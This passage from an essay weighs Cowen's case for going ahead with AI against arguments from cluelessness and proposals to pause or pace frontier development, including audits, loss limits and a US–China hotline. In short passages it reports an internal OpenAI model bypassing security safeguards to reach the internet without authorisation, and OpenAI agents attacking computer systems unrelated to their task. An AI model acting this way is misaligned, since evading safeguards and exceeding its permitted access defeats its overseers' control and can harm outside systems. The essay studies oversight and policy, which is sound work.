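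He doesn't defend the principle beyond noting that many people share the intuition. The principle also fits his own example badly. The choice of beach could save or end millions of lives, so if the beaches are only roughly equal, a hundred deaths should matter to the choice almost as little as a broken leg. Greaves's account explains the judgment better. The commander has just as much reason to expect victory at one beach as at the other, so the hundred lives decide the choice. By the same reasoning, the dog's broken leg would decide it too.

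Cowen then lets the commander know a little more. If a windstorm comes that day, the first beach will be better for defeating Hitler. Storms are very unlikely at that time of year, and without one the commander still has no idea which beach is better. Cowen says the commander should choose the first beach. Suppose the chance of a storm is 2%, and landing there in a storm raises the chance of victory by 50 percentage points. Choosing that beach then adds one percentage point to the overall chance of victory, which matters far more than the dog. Cowen thinks Lenman's argument depends on people knowing nothing about the major consequences of their actions, and he thinks they usually know something.

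In another example, a bioterror attack has given a million American children smallpox, and doctors have two experimental remedies. Either might cure between 300,000 and 600,000 of the children, but one seems slightly more likely to cure more. Cowen says the doctors should use that one, even if the range ran from no children to all of them. The same would be true if a new invention, such as genetic engineering, made the distant future harder to predict. That unpredictability would exist whether or not the doctors cured the children, and curing them would still be a definite good.

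A follower of Knight could object that people often can't assign probabilities. Cowen replies that even Knightian uncertainty comes in degrees. He may have "no idea" about his birthday surprise and "no idea" about intelligent life on other planets, but he is much less ignorant about the birthday. People often have a slight sense of which option is better, even when they can't put a number on it.

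He calls his conclusion "big event consequentialism". People should give special weight to very large goods and harms, such as a nuclear attack, a smallpox epidemic or global poverty, and less weight to small ones, such as making American families $20 richer. He warns that people easily fall for ideologies that promise amazing benefits, so they may do better by pursuing smaller goals. They should also be tentative in their views about means. He compares choosing a policy to betting on a crooked roulette wheel that lands on two slightly too often, where two is the best bet but will still usually lose.

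### Extinction as the largest event

Cowen didn't mention this paper in his 2023 post. Critics can point out that human extinction is larger than anything on his 2006 list, and that the windstorm determined the choice of beach even though it was very unlikely. The superforecasters' and specialists' low forecasts of extinction by AI are also slight clues about a major consequence. In 2023 Cowen treated the risk as one distant possibility among many, but by his 2006 standard even an unlikely event deserves attention if it is big enough.

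The paper also weakens Cowen's complaint that Alexander ignored Knightian uncertainty. If such uncertainty comes in degrees, people still have to ask whether the danger from AI is more like the birthday surprise or life on other planets.

But the windstorm decides the choice only because the commander knows of no other important difference between the beaches. Going ahead with AI and slowing it down differ in many known ways, so a slight clue about extinction decides the choice only if it outweighs those differences. Suppose a one-year delay would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that would save eight million lives on average. About 62 million people die each year, and if AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths from the day it arrived, about six million people would die because of the delay. The 0.1 points and the tenth are made-up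 figures, and if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by only half as much, it would lead to more deaths than it prevented on average.

People who think the case for caution is overwhelming usually count the value of future lives that extinction would prevent. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) questions whether anyone knows that the long-run future would be good on balance. It finds that if people are ignorant enough about this, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than giving to certain global health charities. The critics would then have to rely mainly on the deaths of people living now, as in the calculation above.

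Cowen can also reply that the harm in his main examples is near and definite. The bomber has a bomb, and the children already have smallpox. With AI, the harm is uncertain, and some of the benefits have already arrived. The smallpox example resembles his case for going ahead with AI, because helping the children adds a definite good now to a future that is unpredictable either way. His warning about ideologies could apply to people who predict the end of the world as well as to those who promise paradise. His roulette wheel is also a reason to doubt any particular plan for slowing AI.

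This defence is difficult to maintain in the windstorm example, where the harm is uncertain and Cowen still wants the commander to act on it. He also says that people should at least try to make the Manhattan explosion less likely, so he isn't thinking only of certain harms. Suppose the New York police get a tip about the bomber that is 5% likely to be true. They should probably clear midtown for a day, even though the lost business is certain and the explosion is unlikely. Cowen could reply that the evidence about AI is much worse than such a tip, or that a slowdown would cost much more than a day's business. Both replies are reasonable, but they require him to discuss the evidence and the costs rather than just say that nobody can foresee the future.

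The benefits of AI are also uncertain. In March 2023 people could already use GPT-4 for programming and tutoring, and a pause on more powerful systems would not have taken it away. AI's help with other existential risks, which Cowen also counted as a benefit, was as speculative as the danger from AI.

The unpredictability that Cowen and Lenman discuss builds up over generations, as different people are born and do different things. An AI catastrophe in the 2030s would not be that kind of long-run effect. Not knowing who will be alive in 2300 is no reason to think a catastrophe in the 2030s unlikely. The 2006 paper therefore counts more against Cowen's claim that high estimates should not move us than against his claim that we should go ahead, which also depends on what we would lose and gain by delaying.

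### Growth in *Stubborn Attachments*

Cowen returned to the problem in his book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). He argued that if small gains get lost in long-run uncertainty, people need to aim for something large, and he chose sustained economic growth, limited by respect for human rights. Few other foreseeable differences between policies are as big as the long-run effect of faster growth. Over a century, an economy that grows by 2% a year becomes about 7 times larger, while one that grows by 3% becomes about 19 times larger.

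In *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, Mowshowitz saw the 2023 post as essentially this book and its "radical agnosticism" applied to AI. As he understands Cowen, nobody can make useful predictions beyond the short term, so the best way to help the future is to make the economy grow, and arguments about how AI works are irrelevant. This would explain how Cowen could be both agnostic and optimistic about AI, since he would be relying on a general rule that growth is good for people rather than on a detailed forecast.

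Mowshowitz accepts that rule for almost every technology, including GPT-4, and thinks most of the technologies people have suppressed were good. He trusts growth as long as the future depends on what people want and decide, but not once AI systems become capable enough to make those decisions themselves.

The arithmetic of growth also makes extinction look worse. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2% to 3% a year. A one-year delay would then leave people about 1% poorer in every later year. If welfare rises in proportion to income, the delay loses about 1% of the future's value. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would gain about as much. If extra income matters less to people as they get richer, the loss is smaller, and an even smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay. Cowen wants growth to last, so he can't ignore this comparison. He could answer that a society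 that turns down growth also becomes more fragile, as his 2023 post suggested.

### When the clues point both ways

These calculations assume that a slowdown would make extinction less likely, but people can be clueless about that too. In *Pause For Thought*, a later post about proposals to pause AI, Alexander says the main benefit would be to give alignment research time to catch up. But he adds that researchers do this work better with more advanced AI systems to experiment on, and that a long pause would let rivals catch up. If dangerous AI were imminent and China were two years behind, the ideal pause would last just under two years, but people might not know how close the danger is or how large the lead is. Others worry that AI would advance more suddenly after a pause, leaving less time to correct mistakes.

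Greaves's description of complex cluelessness fits this well, and the windstorm example no longer helps. Suppose the commander also learns that the second beach will be better in fog, and he can't tell whether fog or a storm is more likely. He then has two slight clues about a major consequence but still no reason to prefer either beach.

Not knowing whether a slowdown would be better or worse in the long run than going ahead gives no reason to favour either. Opponents of a slowdown therefore can't cite this ignorance as a reason for companies to carry on. Going ahead changes the distant future just as much, and calling it the default doesn't make its effects any easier to foresee. Supporters of a slowdown can't cite the same ignorance either, even if they call their policy cautious. Either side may have reasons that don't depend on ignorance about the long run, such as the freedom to do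 research or a duty not to endanger people without their consent.

Mogensen considers people who represent such deep uncertainty by a range of probabilities. Under the "maximality rule", they should prefer one act to another only if it has the higher expected value on every set of probabilities they consider reasonable. He compares the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on average to grant the wish of a critically ill child, with the Against Malaria Foundation, which can save a young child's life for about $4,500. Once donors consider all the indirect effects, either charity may have the higher expected value, depending on which reasonable probabilities they use. Mogensen concludes that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation.

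The same rule would allow both sides of the AI dispute to do as they like. Suppose a slowdown lowers the total risk of extinction by three percentage points under one reasonable set of probabilities and raises it by one under another. If nothing else matters, the rule permits someone to support or oppose the slowdown. Some readers will find the result about charities so strange that they reject the rule. Mogensen claims only that nobody has a convincing alternative that takes the uncertainty seriously and still favours the charities effective altruists recommend, not that the rule is certainly right.

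Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) draws a more sweeping conclusion in *Cluelessness*, a forum essay with the same main title as Greaves's paper. His concern is "unawareness", which covers outcomes that nobody has thought of and outcomes that people can describe only vaguely. He argues that to prefer one act to another for the good of everyone, people need reason to expect that they would still prefer it if they could add up all its consequences across the universe. He thinks their understanding is far too coarse for that, so the good of everyone never justifies preferring any act to any other. He doesn't think people may assume that the unknown effects cancel out, because discovering one of them should change what they expect of the rest. One of his examples is work to reduce the risk from AI, which he finds does good on some reasonable estimates and harm on others.

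This agnosticism is more radical than Cowen's, and it doesn't support going ahead with AI development. DiGiovanni thinks other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people. His argument also applies only to people who want to benefit everyone, however distant. A government that wants its citizens to be alive in twenty years has a narrower aim, which it can pursue without knowing what will happen in other galaxies. It still has to judge how a slowdown would affect those twenty years, which is difficult.

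*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people set aside the effects they are clueless about and decide on the basis of the rest. Kollin and colleagues think this favours near-term causes over attempts to improve the far future. The proposal favours Cowen if people have no idea how slowing AI down would affect the chance of a catastrophe in the next few decades, because they would then set the catastrophe aside and consider only AI's visible benefits. But if they have good reason to think a slowdown would make a catastrophe less likely, they have to weigh that against the benefits.

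In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. It attracted 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*), but the three judges, Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, did not significantly change their minds and withheld the top prize of up to $50,000. Elliott Thornley's winning essay argued that people can at least rule out any act that is not the best choice under at least one reasonable set of probabilities. Clifton accepted that this might rule out many strategies, but he thought that passing this test gives an act only very weak support, which is not enough to override other moral views. For example, working for a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice under one set of probabilities and a terrible choice under another, which might favour leaving to campaign for a pause.

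Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected to the sharp cut-off in the maximality rule. If a hundred sets of probabilities all favour a slowdown, a follower of the rule should prefer it, but if one of the hundred disagrees, the preference disappears. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible probabilities. Vinding wants justification to come in degrees, much as Cowen said in 2006 that Knightian uncertainty does. One of his measures takes the gap between the midpoints of two ranges of expected value and divides it by half the sum of their widths. If slowing down is worth between 0 and 10, and going ahead between −2 and 6, the midpoints are 3 apart and half the sum of the widths is 9, so slowing down leads by a third. If the best case for going ahead is worth 12 instead of 6, the two options tie. Clifton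 doubted that anyone could say clearly enough where such ranges begin and end.

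## Whether slowing down was a real option

Not knowing how AI will turn out favours neither going ahead nor holding back, so Cowen's advice to take the plunge depends on what he thought people could still do about AI. In the essay that The Free Press reprinted, he said that there was no "ongoing stasis" option, that Americans had already taken the plunge, and that waiting would only let China shape the technology. These remarks mix three claims: that the old calm is ending whatever anyone does, that nobody can stop AI, and that nobody can usefully delay AI or change how it turns out. Cowen needs the third claim, because someone who accepts only the first two can still want AI companies to go more slowly.

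Parents can't stop their children from growing up and wanting to drive, for instance. Governments still set a minimum age and require lessons and a test, and fewer teenagers die on the roads as a result.

Mowshowitz doubted that the period had been as calm as Cowen said. In his lifetime people had gone from rotary telephones to spending most of the day on phones and computers, and in March 2020 daily life changed, he thought, faster than ever before. He also pointed out that people live safely in many countries besides the United States, so he didn't expect the end of American dominance to put him in physical danger.

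Even if Cowen is right about the calm, he is comparing going ahead with AI to giving it up altogether. He feared that Americans who did nothing would go through the upheaval anyway and "quite possibly get nothing in return". If developers took two years longer, people would get the same medicines and software two years late, which is a real loss but a much smaller one.

Hardly anyone in the exchange thought that people could stop AI. Mowshowitz had no hope of preventing OpenAI's next model, GPT-5, and knew nobody who did. The open letter called only for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and Mowshowitz reckoned that at most four organisations could have trained one in that time. Yudkowsky, the exception, wanted to shut down the scaling of AI until researchers had solved alignment, with military strikes on data centres if necessary, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted.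 The objection that nobody can stop AI is therefore a good answer to Yudkowsky's proposal but not to the proposal for a six-month pause.

### Replies to the question about the plane

Mowshowitz replied to Cowen's imagined reader that he would not board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land safely. If he had to board some plane eventually, he would build a different one. If everyone on Earth would eventually be on a plane, he would start working on aeroplane safety.

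This reply is good because the surer people are that they will have to live with advanced AI, the more they gain from making it safer. But it assumes that researchers have time to do that before the AI is deployed. Cowen thought they didn't, because a Chinese lab could deploy it first and expose everyone to the risk.

Mowshowitz called a race with China the nightmare that people like him had been warning about for decades. He then supposed, without endorsing the numbers, that there is a 50% chance everyone dies if Americans build AGI quickly and a 75% chance if they leave it to China. In that case, he said, Americans might have to race "with heavy hearts", but they should admit that they were doing the most dangerous thing anyone had ever done, and not "pretend the 50% risk is undefined and therefore almost zero".

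Admitting the risk would change what a government does during the race. A government that believes the danger is 50% will work hard to bring it down to 45% and will keep looking for a way out of the race, while one that thinks of the danger as undefined may do neither. Mowshowitz also thought that Cowen's pessimism about a deal could help bring about the race Cowen predicted, since a government sure that its rival will refuse a deal has little reason to offer one.

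### Aschenbrenner's alternative to pausing

Aschenbrenner conceded more to Cowen than Mowshowitz did. He accepted that the future was very uncertain, wanted the United States to beat China and saw little use in a six-month pause. Yet he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% within twenty years, and he wanted people to do far more about it.

Cowen had asked for historical reasoning, so Aschenbrenner offered the history of nuclear weapons. He expected AGI to be the most powerful weapon ever built, and concluded that free countries must get it before a dictatorship does and that its owners must be able to control it. During the Cold War, he wrote, stray geese nearly triggered an early warning system and an American nuclear launch. Having more missiles than the Soviet Union would not have protected against such an accident. In 2023 he knew of no convincing technical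 plan for controlling AI systems more capable than people.

His model was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped companies develop COVID-19 vaccines in under a year. He wanted billion-dollar projects to bring the best machine-learning researchers to alignment, and thought private donors and companies could pay for them. AI companies would let outside auditors test each powerful new model before release. If a model could help somebody build a bioweapon, or could copy itself across the internet and survive attempts to shut it down, the company would hold it back until it passed safety checks. Otherwise the company could go as fast as it liked. Auditors could also check how easily spies could steal the model.

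He preferred this to a pause for several reasons. Companies would spend the six months preparing their computers and algorithms for a bigger training run afterwards. Alignment researchers were making too little progress to use the extra time well. A false alarm would make people slower to respond to a real one, and Americans could use up their lead over China only once. He could imagine supporting a pause later, if tests produced credible evidence of an imminent catastrophe or AI caused a disaster comparable to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

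Aschenbrenner thought Cowen's attitude to AI resembled that of the German health minister, who first called COVID-19 harmless, then called its spread inevitable, and did nothing in either case. The virus was going to spread, but vaccines still saved many of the people who later caught it. Cowen had understood this in 2020, when he argued against simply letting the virus spread and his Fast Grants programme paid for research on it. Aschenbrenner was asking him to treat AI the same way.

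One weakness of the comparison is that vaccine developers could give their product to thousands of volunteers and count how many fell ill, whereas alignment researchers can't run such a trial on systems that don't exist yet. A large budget might therefore pay for a lot of research without producing a system that people can control. Companies would then have to hold back their models while a competitor caught up, which is the choice Cowen thought Americans should refuse.

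Tests before release would also miss dangers that arise inside the company. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that an internal OpenAI model bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without authorisation.

### How long American companies could wait

How long Americans can delay without losing their lead depends on how far behind their rivals are. In 2023 Aschenbrenner called the American lead healthy, and Mowshowitz wasn't convinced that Chinese companies could do more than imitate. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports an estimate by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

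A lead of six to twelve months makes Cowen's argument about China strong against a long delay by Americans alone but weak against a short one. If American companies took three months longer over their next models and Chinese companies kept up their pace, the Americans would still be three to nine months ahead. If they took three years longer, they would be far behind.

The lead also depends partly on what Americans do. Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation, so slower progress in the United States may also slow progress in China. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) thought that American companies had recently made distillation harder and that Chinese companies were falling behind as a result. The American government also restricts exports of the advanced chips that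 AI developers need. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks reasonable precautions will not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. He assumes the same short lead as Cowen but gives the opposite advice, because he thinks a deal is worth giving up some of that lead. If he is wrong about China, Americans would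 lose time and might get nothing for it.

### Agreements and past restraint

In 2023, Cowen saw no prospect of international cooperation. By November 2026, the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomed these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline doesn't slow anyone down, but it is more cooperation than Cowen thought possible.

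Each side in an agreement to slow down would need to know whether the other was keeping it. Mowshowitz thought in 2023 that training was the best stage to control, because it takes a lot of money, time and specialised equipment. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they can't tell from outside what its chips are computing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. This could work among companies that agree to it, but Amodei accepted that checking on an authoritarian government would be much harder.

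Aschenbrenner drew a further objection from arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to large cuts in their arsenals, but each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. If they had cut to almost none, either could have gained a decisive advantage by cheating. He thought a halt to AI would be unstable in the same way, because better chips and algorithms make a powerful model easier to build every year, and a country that cheated would soon overtake everyone who had stopped. This is a strong objection to a complete halt but a weaker one to an agreement to go more slowly, since the countries that kept the agreement would still be advancing and a cheating country would have further to go to overtake them.

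People have held back other technologies. In 1974 biologists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and after a conference at Asilomar the next year they resumed most of them under safety rules. The nuclear powers suspended testing in 1958. The Soviet Union and the United States started again in 1961, but two years later they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, where other countries could detect the fallout. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of human embryos that were later born, even though the country might have gained from leading the field.

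None of these cases is a close match for AI. The biologists lost only a little time, the nuclear powers went on testing underground, and edited babies offered nobody a quick profit or a military advantage. Still, the cases contradict the claim that rivals never hold back.

Cowen objected to the open letter partly because temporary government programmes often become permanent. Germany's experience with nuclear power supports him. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government shut its oldest reactors for what it said would be three months. They never reopened, and Germany closed its last reactor in 2023. Mowshowitz answered that the letter first asked companies to pause voluntarily. It did, but it also asked governments to step in if they refused.

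### What companies and governments did in 2026

Amodei came to favour slowing down, but he thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. If Amodei is right, Cowen was correct that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, but Cowen's reasons for going ahead then don't apply to every later year.

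Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in a serious incident a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that September, after its internal model got round the safeguards. Anthropic then postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it still wasn't satisfied in January. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't think a six-week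 delay would ruin the company.

One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished the first stage of training some new models and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule this out. Another commenter thought an employee would expose the company if the delay were a sham.

Even a real delay to one stage of training may not delay dangerous AI by much, because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime. Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. He was more impressed by Amodei's other commitment, an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Amodei suggested that a law should start with 60 to 90 days.

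| Wait before a new model may help build later ones | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These are Lifland's median estimates. They assume that developers apply the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, and he stresses that they are very uncertain. Still, they suggest that what developers delay can matter more than how long they delay it. A company that trains later but keeps using its best models for research loses little time, while one that waits before using each new model for research loses some time with every generation.

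The White House chose common procedures instead of delay. In September 2026 Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee.

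The accord is close to the outside checking that Aschenbrenner proposed, and it shows that fierce competitors will accept some common obligations. But a company could meet every deadline without delaying a model, and nobody has set a date by which the auditors must finish. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the American government is considering whether to make the accord legally binding.

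OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way for companies to slow down without choosing a date in advance. As Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI systems well enough.

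The proposal would help answer Aaronson's question to the open letter's signatories about how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. But loss doesn't reflect the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems, so a company could respect the limit and still make its model much more capable. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's loss figures and setting out the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Companies rarely share such data, so the exchange is a small step towards limits that others can check.

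### What a slowdown could cost

A delay that makes AI safer also postpones any good AI would do. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease only a few years before doctors could cure it. If he is right about the cures, a delay of a few years would mean that many families lose someone in the same way. Supporters of a slowdown have to weigh those deaths against the ones they hope to prevent.

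A long slowdown would also give a great deal of power to whoever enforced it. Cowen complained that people who fear AI are too ready to strengthen the state, and the danger of doing so grows with time because training gets cheaper. If the cost of training a particular model halves every year, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $3 million in five years and $100,000 in ten. At first a government would have to watch only a few large companies, but by the end it would have to watch thousands of small firms and universities. Bostrom once imagined a state controlling cheap and dangerous technologies by making everyone wear a tag with cameras and microphones and having officials look into anything suspicious.

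Private companies could also gain power. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) writes that the word "frontier" in Amodei's call to slow the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat", meaning a barrier that protects a leading company from competitors. The heads of several rival companies quickly agreed with Amodei's September essay, and Trent might take this as a sign that slowing down suits companies already in front. A company's interest in a rule is a good reason to let people outside the industry write it, though it doesn't show that the rule is bad.

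Henry Kautz, an AI researcher who commented on Aaronson's post in 2023, expected a six-month moratorium to last longer than planned and cut off funding for American and European research for years while China pushed ahead. Developers of a system that might hide its intentions could find it very hard to prove it safe, so a government that insisted on proof might never let them resume. Mowshowitz would have accepted a set of robust checks, short of proof, showing that AI was nowhere near a dangerous level.

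The careful developers might also be the only ones to stop. Another of StanislavKrym's commenters imagined that AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly and only a 60% chance if another company does. Anthropic would then make things worse by stopping alone. But its decision might also persuade the others to slow down. Suppose that a slower pace for everyone would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90%, and that r is the probability that the others follow. Stopping is then the better choice if

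90r + 60(1 − r) > 80,

which is true when r is above two thirds. A company that doubts its rivals would follow can still announce that it will slow down if they do, and let outside evaluators check that it keeps its word.
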